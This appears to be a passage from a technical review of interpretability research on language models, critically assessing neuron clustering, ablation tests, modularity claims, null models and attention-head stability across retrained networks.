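The score subtracts the resolution γ for each pair of neurons in the same cluster. Suppose neurons A and B have a link of weight 100, B and C have a link of the same weight, and A and C have none. With γ at 32, a cluster of all three scores 200 − 3 × 32, or 104, while {A, B} with C alone scores 68, so the three stay together. With γ at 64, the cluster of three scores 8 and {A, B} scores 36, so C is in its own cluster. With γ at 128, all three neurons are separate. Unlike Q, this score does not merge small clusters because the rest of the graph is large.

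Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the resulting clusters. Even at γ = 32, two neurons can form a cluster on their own only if their z exceeds 32. By the same Poisson calculation, at most about six unrelated pairs out of 92 billion would have a z that high.

A more serious problem is that neurons can appear together because they respond to the same kind of text. Suppose two neurons each appear in 1% of ten million prompts, but only in the mathematical quarter, so each appears in 4% of the mathematical prompts. Even if they are unrelated within that quarter, they will appear together 4,000 times instead of the expected 1,000. This gives a z of 95, which is enough to put them in one cluster at the two lowest resolutions. With one million prompts, the same two neurons would have a z of only 30, so the meaning of γ also depends on the amount of data.

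The search uses the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden* as an improvement on Louvain. Louvain can move a unit that was the only bridge between two halves of a cluster, leaving both halves in the same cluster with no link between them. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 16% of Louvain's clusters were disconnected. Leiden prevents this by splitting each cluster into well-connected pieces, then treating the pieces as the points of the next, smaller graph. It processes units in random order and makes some merges at random, so its clusters can change with the algorithm seed. Shilov and colleagues report no repeated runs with other seeds.

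### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

After clustering, Shilov and colleagues removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and kept clusters of up to 128 neurons. They then tested the clusters on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. They measured the change in the model's prediction as a KL divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q)

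Here p is a token's probability before the ablation and q is its probability after. The KL is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If the model gave one token a probability of 100% before the ablation, a KL of 0.2 means that this probability fell to 82%, and a KL of 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%.

A cluster explains a prompt if it passes three tests on the same set of layers:

- Necessity: zeroing the cluster's neurons in those layers gives a KL of at least 0.7.
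- Sufficiency: zeroing all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a KL of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: zeroing all the neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a KL of at least 0.7.

Without the last test, a cluster would look sufficient wherever the layers themselves did not matter. "Sufficient" here means only that the cluster can replace the neurons around it, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working.

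The tests are demanding, but there are many chances to pass them on each prompt. Shilov and colleagues list the layers in which a cluster has neurons and test every unbroken run of that list, so a cluster with neurons in six layers gets 21 attempts. They test each cluster on every prompt for which at least one of its neurons was in the top five, and one success by any cluster is enough.

### Six neurons and the word after "an"

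One of the clusters helps the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". The main analysis uses six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14.

To find out how often the model relies on these neurons, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the cluster had passed the test on them. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Zeroing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and another four that were always on gave a median KL of only 0.053.

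Zeroing everything except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, less damage than zeroing the six alone. The remaining neurons may make words that do not fit "an" more likely when the six are missing. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because six neurons drawn from so many will rarely include one that matters for the prompt.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts on which the cluster had passed. They kept the other neurons in those layers at zero, except for the always-on ones.

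| Neurons kept | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Ablating the neurons one at a time would not have revealed the group.

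Other clusters are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average KL from 0.05 to 7.37. In such a cluster, the other neurons may not matter at all.

### What the shuffle keeps and what it breaks

The clusters explained 10.3% of new prompts, which is the main result. To see how much of this depends on which neurons are grouped together, Shilov and colleagues took the clusters that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons between clusters, one layer at a time. This changed the groupings but kept the number of neurons each cluster had in each layer and the number of clusters each neuron belonged to.

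They ran this comparison in a smaller experiment, forming clusters from one million prompts and testing them on 852,263 new ones. The best 10,000 real clusters explained 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled clusters explained 2.91%. These two figures are comparable because they come from the same experiment, whereas the main text compares a baseline of about 3% with the 10.3% from the larger experiment.

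This null model is much stricter than matched random groups drawn from a whole layer, because every neuron in it already belonged to a successful cluster. It also preserves the effects of single neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 23 might be necessary and sufficient by itself for certain prompts. After the shuffle it belongs to another cluster, and if it is that cluster's only neuron in layer 23, the tests on that layer are the same as before and give the same results. Much of the 2.91% could come from such neurons.

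The real clusters therefore explained 3.4 times as many prompts as shuffled clusters, which combine the same components differently. The extra seven percentage points are good evidence that the combinations matter. But the figures are shares of prompts, not of clusters, so they do not show that seven in ten clusters are real. A few good clusters could explain many prompts while thousands of others do no better than their shuffled versions.

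The advantage of real clusters over shuffled ones seems largest for the best clusters. The ten best real clusters at a single resolution in the main experiment explained about 1.5% of prompts, while the ten best shuffled clusters explained less than 0.2%.

Shilov and colleagues do not say how many shuffles they ran or how much the results varied. With only one shuffle, the permutation formula cannot give a p-value below 1/2. That matters less here than in Xu's tests with five controls, because the result is a total over thousands of clusters and hundreds of thousands of prompts and should vary little between shuffles. A larger concern is that they shuffled the neurons only after clustering and left out clusters that had explained nothing. Those clusters add nothing to the real total, but their neurons could have added some successes to the shuffled total. A more complete null model would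 shuffle the neuron lists of the original prompts, then repeat the clustering and the tests.

Repeating the comparison under a stricter definition of success would also help. In the main experiment, 8.7% of prompts had a cluster that explained at least four layers together, and 3.3% had one that explained at least twelve. If single neurons account for most of the shuffled clusters' successes, those successes should become rare when a cluster has to explain four layers. Shilov and colleagues give no shuffled figures for either threshold.

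### Choosing neurons and grouping them

The smaller experiment also compared eight ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer.

| Method | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity × gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activity × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activity × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activity × gradient for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
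| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Main method, neurons shuffled between clusters | 2.91% |
| Activity × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activity only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activity only | 2.53% |

The shuffled clusters, which group influential neurons at random, did slightly better than real clusters of neurons chosen by activity alone. A very active neuron may have little effect on the prediction, and a cluster of such neurons will fail the necessity test even if they are regularly active together. The neurons in a shuffled cluster do affect predictions, though usually not the same predictions.

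Comparing two clustering methods that start from different neurons can therefore be misleading, because the better result may come from the choice of neurons rather than the grouping. Shilov and colleagues shuffled only the clusters from their main method, so nobody knows whether the activity-based clusters would beat their own shuffled versions.

### The other nine tenths

For 89.7% of prompts, no cluster explained even one layer. Some of these predictions may depend on many neurons, in which case there is no small cluster to find. For others, the method may have missed one. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the data may have contained too few relevant prompts, the attributions may have picked the wrong neurons, or the algorithm may have split up neurons that work together. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one cluster, although it may take part in several computations. The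 method also leaves out everything neurons do before the last token, such as processing the numbers in a sum.

For some prompts, zeroing the neurons in any tested set of layers may change the prediction only a little. Layer necessity then fails, so no cluster can pass for those prompts. The 10.3% is therefore not the share of important layers that the clusters explain, and Shilov and colleagues say it is not an upper limit on what small groups of neurons could explain.

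Most clusters do fairly simple things. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 clusters from one resolution that each explained at least ten prompts. It classified 42.3% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens. Only 3.7% dealt with retrieval or computation, including clusters for addition and multiplication. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the clusters but 15.3% of the prompts they explained. Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations because some may be wrong or too broad.

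Shilov and colleagues also say that the clusters depend on the resolution and on the data used to build the graph. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, little more than half of what the six explained together, so much of the result depends on combining clusters from different resolutions. Coverage was 10.2% on the prompts used to build the clusters and 10.3% on new ones, which counts against overfitting. But two sets of clusters can explain equally many prompts without containing the same neurons. Building the graph separately from two halves of the data would show whether the same clusters return, but they report no such test. They also studied only one model, so the results don't show whether similar clusters would form in another model or after retraining.

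### Modules judged by activity

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, took a different approach to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They recorded every neuron's activity on 7,000 prompts in seven categories, such as coding, mathematics, translation and writing. They then divided all the neurons and all the prompts into the same number of groups, from 5 to 20, and paired each group of neurons with a group of prompts. Their algorithm starts from k-means or a similar method and moves one neuron or prompt at a time to increase

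score = average activity inside the pairs × balance of their sizes

The activity is relative to each neuron's own average. The balance term keeps the algorithm from creating one huge module and many tiny ones.

Yu and colleagues compared their modules with those from five other clustering methods. Theirs had the highest score in every case, as expected, because none of the other methods is designed to maximise that score. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activity in each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 75.4% of 1,400 new prompts, compared with 73.4% for the best of the other methods and 14% for guessing.

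Yu and colleagues report no null model, ablation or repeated runs. A rough calculation can rule out the simplest null model, in which the activities are independent noise. In that case, a neuron's average over a group of 700 prompts would vary by about 0.04, and picking the best of ten groups would give an average of about 0.06. They report 0.70, so the neurons clearly vary together. But neurons can vary together for many reasons, including the language or length of a prompt, and a useful null model would keep those correlations.

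The classifier's accuracy needs a comparison with random groups even more, because random groups might predict a prompt's category just as well, as random attention heads did in Quirke's tests. Yu and colleagues also report that modules for programming, mathematics and writing appear whether they divide the neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules. But the prompts came in equal numbers from seven categories, including these three, so the modules may reflect the choice of prompts. Shuffling neurons between modules within each layer and retraining the classifier would show how much of the 75.4% accuracy depends on the grouping. Ablating each module would show whether the model needs it for the function in its label.

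## Language, formal, social and physical reasoning in six language models

Yu and colleagues found modules that matched some of their seven categories of prompt, but did not ablate any of them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) also started from preset categories, but they selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and then ablated them. They took the categories from neuroscience, where brain scans suggest that people use partly separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds.

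Han and colleagues group tasks instead of units. They list the neurons that matter most for each task, then check whether tasks from the same domain have similar lists. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights: two Qwen2.5 models, two Mistral models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

### From pairs of problems to lists of neurons

Every problem comes as a minimal pair, two versions that differ in one detail and have different correct answers.

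| Domain | Tasks | Original version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" → stand | "The actress" → stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 → 3 | 130 − 129 → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | a rubber duck in a bath → floats | an iron chain in a pool → sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won → joyful | Ali lost → sad |

The formal tasks cover arithmetic (nine tasks), logic (four), and code and simple algorithms (seven). For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the problems where the model got both versions right, and dropped a task if this happened less than 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). This left 35 of the 46 tasks for OLMo and all 46 for the larger Qwen model.

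They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to the choice between the two answers:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient here is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 after "The actresses" and 1 after "The actress", and a gradient of 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, which estimates how much the model's preference for "stand" would fall if the neuron's activity were changed from 3 to 1. A neuron that responds to plurals but doesn't affect the choice of verb has an attribution of zero.

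Han and colleagues calculated this score at the last token of each prompt and summed it over all problems in a task. For each task they kept the neurons with the highest positive totals, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest).

### Overlap within and across domains

The overlap of two lists is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one (the Jaccard index). Two lists of 1,000 neurons that share 200 have an overlap of 200/1,800, or 11%. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for a diagram but used the raw values for their reported averages and tests.

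The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The table shows the overlaps by domain and the ablation results discussed below, all in percentages or percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | p | Accuracy lost within | Accuracy lost in other domains | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | <0.0001 | 32.0 | 3.0 | <0.0001 |
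| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 0.005 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 0.021 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.017 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.074 |

An overlap of 12.9% is large compared with chance but small in absolute terms. In the smallest model, each task has a list of its 1,311 most important neurons. Two tasks from the same domain share about 260 of these, or about a fifth, and two from different domains share about 80. Li and Subramani describe neuron overlaps of up to 0.12 between tasks as low, though they built their lists differently. Han and colleagues call an overlap of about the same size substantial because they compare it with the overlap across domains.

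Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks without using the domain labels. They linked each task to the five tasks with the most similar lists, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups until four were left. The ARI between these groups and the four domains was 0.78. For comparison, a grouping that matched the domains except for placing four of the 20 formal tasks in the physical group would score 0.75. The domains therefore describe the overlaps well. The result is not evidence that four is the right number of groups, because Han and colleagues chose that number themselves.

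### What chance would give

If two lists each contain a random fraction p of all neurons, they share p² of the neurons, and 2p − p² are on at least one list. The expected overlap is therefore

p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is 0.05%, or one or two shared neurons in the smallest model. The overlap across domains is about 60 times as high, so the domains are far from separate by this standard.

Random lists are too weak a baseline, however, because some neurons matter for almost every task. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the top 0.5% of neurons for seven tasks and reports that at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across tasks in two Gemma models. If about 80 such neurons were on every list, they would account for all the overlap across domains in Han and colleagues' smallest model.

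A better null model would preserve the number of lists each neuron appears on. A neuron on f lists adds one shared neuron to f(f − 1)/2 pairs of tasks, regardless of which tasks they are. Fixing f for every neuron therefore fixes the total amount of sharing, so the only thing that can vary is how much of it falls within domains and how much between them.

The null model should also keep each task's number of neurons in each layer. Most of the important neurons for all four domains are in the middle and late layers, but language also has many in the early ones. This difference in depth could explain some of language's separation from the other domains. Depth alone would produce little overlap, since random lists drawn from the same quarter of the layers would overlap by only 0.2%. Shuffling neurons between the lists one layer at a time, as Shilov and colleagues did with their clusters, would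 keep both properties.

Han and colleagues instead kept all the overlaps and shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times. For each shuffle, they recalculated the difference between the average overlap within domains and the average overlap across domains. No shuffle matched the real difference, either averaged over models or in any single model. Neurons common to every task cannot explain this, because they raise the overlap of every pair of tasks.

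But shuffling labels treats the 46 tasks as independent evidence, and many are closely related. Eight of the formal tasks are the same sums with two or three numbers, in digits or in words. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, in which the model sees two labelled examples and then labels a third case. Neurons that copy a label from the examples could appear on all seven lists even if they have nothing to do with physics. Three of the social tasks also use two labelled examples, so comparing them with the physical tasks would show how much the template contributes.

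*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), an earlier study with different language tasks, found less unity among them. It compared five tasks on grammar and word forms with five that use language for purposes such as reasoning, and its overlap results showed no sign of a single region that serves all language tasks.

### A thousandth of the neurons or a twentieth

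Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with shorter and longer lists. The last column applies the formula for random lists.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Two random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Domains differ significantly at every list length, but the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists must overlap more by chance. Chance explains only part of the rise in overlap across domains, since random lists of 5% of neurons would overlap by 2.6%. The neurons further down the lists are mostly less specialised, so the claim that domains use "largely distinct" neurons holds for the most influential neurons but much less for the rest.

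### Ablating one task's neurons during another

To test the estimates, Han and colleagues ablated the neurons of one task (the source) while the model worked on another (the target). They gave the model the target's original problem, but set the source's neurons to the values they take on the target's alternative problem. For example, the model works out 132 − 129 with the neurons for addition in words set to their values on 130 − 129. If those neurons help determine the answer, it should move from 3 towards 1.

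They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. They did not ablate random neurons, but neurons from another domain are a stricter control because they are equal in number and also have a large estimated effect on some task.

Formal reasoning accounts for much of the 25.9-point average loss within domains. Its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points. Overlap would fall less, from 12.9% to 11.4%.

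The ablation test also partly repeats the overlap result, because two tasks from the same domain share about a fifth of their neurons. Ablating one task's list therefore ablates many neurons already thought to matter for the other task. Ablating only the unshared neurons in that list would show whether they matter for the other task too, much as Wang tested the induction cluster without its induction heads.

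The evidence is weakest for the social domain. Ablating social neurons did four times as much damage to other social tasks as to tasks in other domains (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from other domains reduced accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, compared with 7.9 for social neurons (p = 0.146). The test is hard for a small domain to pass. Nine tasks chosen at random often include many formal ones, and ablating the neurons for one formal task heavily damages the others, so a random group can easily look more unified than the social tasks. These results can't distinguish a weak social group from no group.

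The group of units for social reasoning is also weak in a model built differently. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose training objective includes a spatial layout of its units. Units selected for reasoning about minds responded more strongly to such problems by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for units selected for demanding arithmetic when given arithmetic problems of that kind.

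The damage depended heavily on the replacement value. Han and colleagues compared their method with mean ablation in the smaller Qwen model.

| Domain | Loss within, alternative values | Loss within, mean ablation | Loss in other domains, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Values from the alternative problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. The 25.9 points therefore overstate how much the models depend on these neurons. The difference between domains remains with either mean or zero ablation.

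The p-values for this check are doubtful. For physical reasoning under mean ablation, Han and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 from shuffling the tasks' labels. Such a shuffle would label nine of the 46 tasks as physical at random. About 3% of the time, at least seven of those nine would be formal tasks, and the averages in the table imply that such a group would show a larger contrast than the real physical tasks do. The p-value should therefore be about 0.03 or more. Perhaps the program shuffled pairs of tasks instead, which would make the p-value too small because pairs that share a task are not independent.

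### Shared meaning or shared reasoning

Tasks from the same domain also use similar words. Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between each pair of tasks' prompts in four ways, and clustered the tasks by each measure as they had by neurons. The clusters that best matched the four domains came from SBERT, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Their ARI with the domains was 0.39, half the 0.78 for neurons. The ARI was 0.36 for averaged word vectors, 0.12 for counts of shared words, and 0.04 for the smaller Qwen model's own input vectors.

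They also fitted a regression that predicts the overlap of two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they share a domain. The coefficient for sharing a domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures of similarity but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity in meaning, as SBERT measures it, evidently accounts for much of the domain effect found with the simpler measures, but not all of it, since the coefficient of 0.14 was still significant.

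None of these measures takes the answers into account. Han and colleagues select neurons by their influence on the next token, and Shilov and colleagues found that many neuron groups selected in a similar way complete phrases or suppress particular tokens. Arithmetic tasks might share neurons because their answers are numbers, whether or not the calculations are done in the same way. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same kind of answer would help to separate the effect of answer type from that of a shared method.

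### GPT-2 as a baseline

Han and colleagues also argue against such explanations on the grounds that overlaps caused by the data or the method should also appear in a model that cannot do the tasks. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which got both versions right on 77% of language problems but only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social ones. The last three rates are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

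GPT-2 had 2.67 times as much overlap within domains as across them (p = 0.0003). The ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05) without the language tasks, but leaving out any other domain had no such effect. GPT-2 therefore shows a division between language and the three kinds of reasoning, but at most weak evidence of divisions among those three. Han and colleagues conclude that division among the kinds of reasoning depends on a model being able to solve the problems.

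This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the prompts alone would produce the domains in any model. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in much more than ability. It has about 200 to 1,000 times fewer weights, less training text, and no training in following instructions. It also has only 36,864 neurons of the relevant kind, so the top 0.1% is 37 neurons. With lists that short, one shared neuron gives an overlap of 1.4% and two give 2.8%, which makes small differences between domains hard to detect.

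Han and colleagues also selected tasks differently for GPT-2. They analysed the large models only on tasks those models could solve, but had to keep every task for GPT-2. When a model does not distinguish between two versions of a problem, there may be no consistent set of neurons behind its choice, in which case the list of top neurons will be mostly noise. That noise would hide any structure the tasks share.

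The difference between overlap within and across domains was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so the supplement is wrong to call GPT-2's effect "an order of magnitude weaker" than in any large model. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it could solve the problems, would be a much better baseline than GPT-2 because it would have the same architecture and number of neurons as the final model.

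### The same relations in six models

The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models. Han and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Suppose that addition shares more neurons with code than with emotion in one model. If the same is true in another model, the two agree on that comparison. Over all such comparisons, and ignoring ties,

tau = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

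Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average between two models was 0.70 for overlaps, so their rankings matched on 85% of the comparisons, and 0.59 for ablation losses, so they matched on about 80%.

Some of that agreement follows from the four domains alone. With 46 tasks, 40% of the comparisons compare a same-domain pair of tasks with a cross-domain pair. If two models agreed on all of these and only by chance on the rest, tau would be 0.40. The observed values are higher, so the models also agree about finer differences, such as which tasks within a domain are closest. The reported p-values wrongly treat pairs of tasks as independent, but a tau of 0.70 would still be hard to explain by chance.

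A table of relations between tasks recurs across the models. The models have different numbers of layers and neurons, and Han and colleagues never match a neuron in one model to a neuron in another. This avoids the problem of matching units but weakens the claim, because two models could have the same table even if their neurons did quite different things, provided that similar tasks used similar neurons within each model.

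The six models come from four families, and their developers probably trained them on many of the same web pages, books and programs, so they are not six independent samples. None is a retrained copy of another, so their agreement does not show how much a single model would change with a new training seed.

In comparing the models with brains, Han and colleagues liken the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same trait, and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. Active neurons use no extra energy in the models, so Han and colleagues argue that saving energy cannot be necessary for specialisation. They propose, but did not test, that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. The models may also have picked up part of the division from the human writing they were all trained on, since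 people tend to write about arithmetic, objects and feelings in different places and with different words. Han and colleagues also note that nobody has tested many of these tasks in brain scans, and that they assigned those tasks to domains based on what is generally known about each network.

### A looser match with cognitive skills

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) found almost no match between a model's organisation and human categories. Bhandari, Chen and Gao sorted 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory, planning, reading and empathy, into four functions: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They then took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills each question required.

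They also pruned three language models of about seven billion weights (Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna) separately for every dataset, removing the weights with the smallest estimated effect on it. Their units are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, which they call modules. The importance of a matrix for a dataset is

importance = (1 − change in accuracy after pruning) × share of the matrix's weights that survive

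where the change counts as positive in either direction. Multiplying this by the number of questions that need a skill, and adding up over the datasets, links every skill to every matrix. Two skills have a strong link if they depend on the same matrices, and two matrices have a strong link if they serve the same skills.

Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills with Louvain and compared the clusters with the four functions. The match was no better than chance, with an ARI between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models, both pruning methods and every amount of pruning. They then clustered the matrices with consensus clustering, combining 100 runs of Louvain. These clusters differed significantly in their mix of skills (p < 0.05), but the skills had already determined the clusters, so the test has the problem that Gao and colleagues found.

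In a fairer test, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a cluster's skills, changing only the matrices in that cluster. As a control, they trained matrices of the same type one or two layers away. If the cluster held the relevant skills, training it should have improved accuracy more than training the control matrices. Training the cluster changed the weights more, but accuracy was not significantly different, and training all the matrices worked best. However, the validation sets had only 100 questions. If the accuracies come from those questions, each has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

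The two studies disagree less than their ARIs of 0.78 and about 0 suggest, because they use units of very different sizes. A weight matrix connects thousands of neurons, and neurons for arithmetic and for grammar can share the same one. Li and Subramani found that in the Gemma-2 models, with one attribution method, two tasks shared 62% to 100% of their important heads and neuron blocks, but at most 12% of their important individual neurons.

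The skill labels may also be too broad to reveal a division. Most multiple-choice questions need reasoning, working memory and problem-solving at once, so these skills will be linked to mostly the same matrices even in a model with specialised parts. Han and colleagues avoided this by writing two versions of each problem that differ in one detail. Running their 46 tasks through the pruning method would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the units.

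## Whether attention heads return after retraining and across checkpoints

Nobody knows whether the clusters that Xu, Wang, and Shilov and colleagues found would form again after retraining. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether single attention heads return. They look for a head with the same behaviour in each retrained network, or follow one head through the checkpoints of a single training run.

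### Units must be matched first

Heads, like neurons, have no fixed identity from one trained network to the next. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, although its layer is not.

Researchers have to match units across networks before they can compare them. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of retrained networks, looked for a one-to-one match between the units of two networks. It also used spectral clustering to match groups of units. A simpler method matches each unit in the first network with the most similar unit in the second. But picking the best match raises the measured similarity even if the networks have nothing in common.

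Suppose two unrelated networks, A and B, have four heads each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average similarity is 0.45, but the best matches average 0.625. A2 and A3 share the same best match, B3. If every head must have its own partner, the highest possible average is 0.575, still well above 0.45.

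The highest similarity expected by chance rises with the number of candidates. If similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 independent candidates averages 0.59, the best of 16 averages 0.63 and the best of 64 averages 0.68.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić studied this problem for whole layers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. This makes deeper models look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle how one model's inputs are paired with the other's. After each shuffle, they recompute all the similarities and take the highest, then count how often these shuffled maximums reach the observed value. *What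 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction.

Earlier studies reported that different models represent inputs more similarly as the models get larger. After the correction, most of this trend disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, but different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different null model for single neurons. It compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs in different models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same method. The method finds each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other model, then subtracts a baseline computed from a randomly rotated version of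 that model's layer. Each "neuron" in the rotated layer is a random mixture of the real ones, so the baseline estimates the correlation to expect from the layer's information alone, whichever neurons carry it. A neuron counts as universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

### Attention heads in 1,210 networks

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 networks, 50 for each of 24 small transformer designs and five for each of two versions of GPT-2 small. The small designs had 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of them had no neuron blocks.

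Bali and colleagues compared heads by which tokens they attend to. For each prompt, a head's attention matrix has a row for each token, listing how strongly the head attends from that token to the same token and each earlier one. The similarity of two heads is the cosine between their matrices, which is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same tokens. Bali and colleagues averaged this similarity over 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens. A head's stability is its similarity to its best match in the same layer of another retrained network, averaged over all the other retrained networks.

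In an eight-layer network with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. In most designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The difference between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. The 12-layer networks were also trained on more text and different data, which could have contributed to their larger difference, but this does not affect the trend from two to eight layers.

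Stability rose slightly when heads could be matched with heads in any layer, which Bali and colleagues attribute to the larger number of candidates. Most of the best matches were still at the same or a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

Stability also depended on the training method. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. With two layers, it can only be 1 or −1 because two points always lie on a line. Bali and colleagues therefore trained matching networks with AdamW, a version of the usual Adam training method that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This weight decay clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer networks and in all those without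 neuron blocks, and it barely changed how well they predicted text.

### What would chance give?

Bali and colleagues report no chance baseline, so it is hard to say how much a stability of 0.70 means. Two attention matrices can be similar without any shared function. The first token can only attend to itself, and the second has only two choices. If two heads each put all their attention on one randomly chosen token, their expected similarity on a prompt of n tokens is

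(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

This is 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and concluded that longer prompts reveal more differences between networks. At least part of this fall would also occur with random heads.

The difference in stability between the most and least stable layers was slightly smaller in networks with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8, possibly because a head is more likely to have a close match among 16 candidates.

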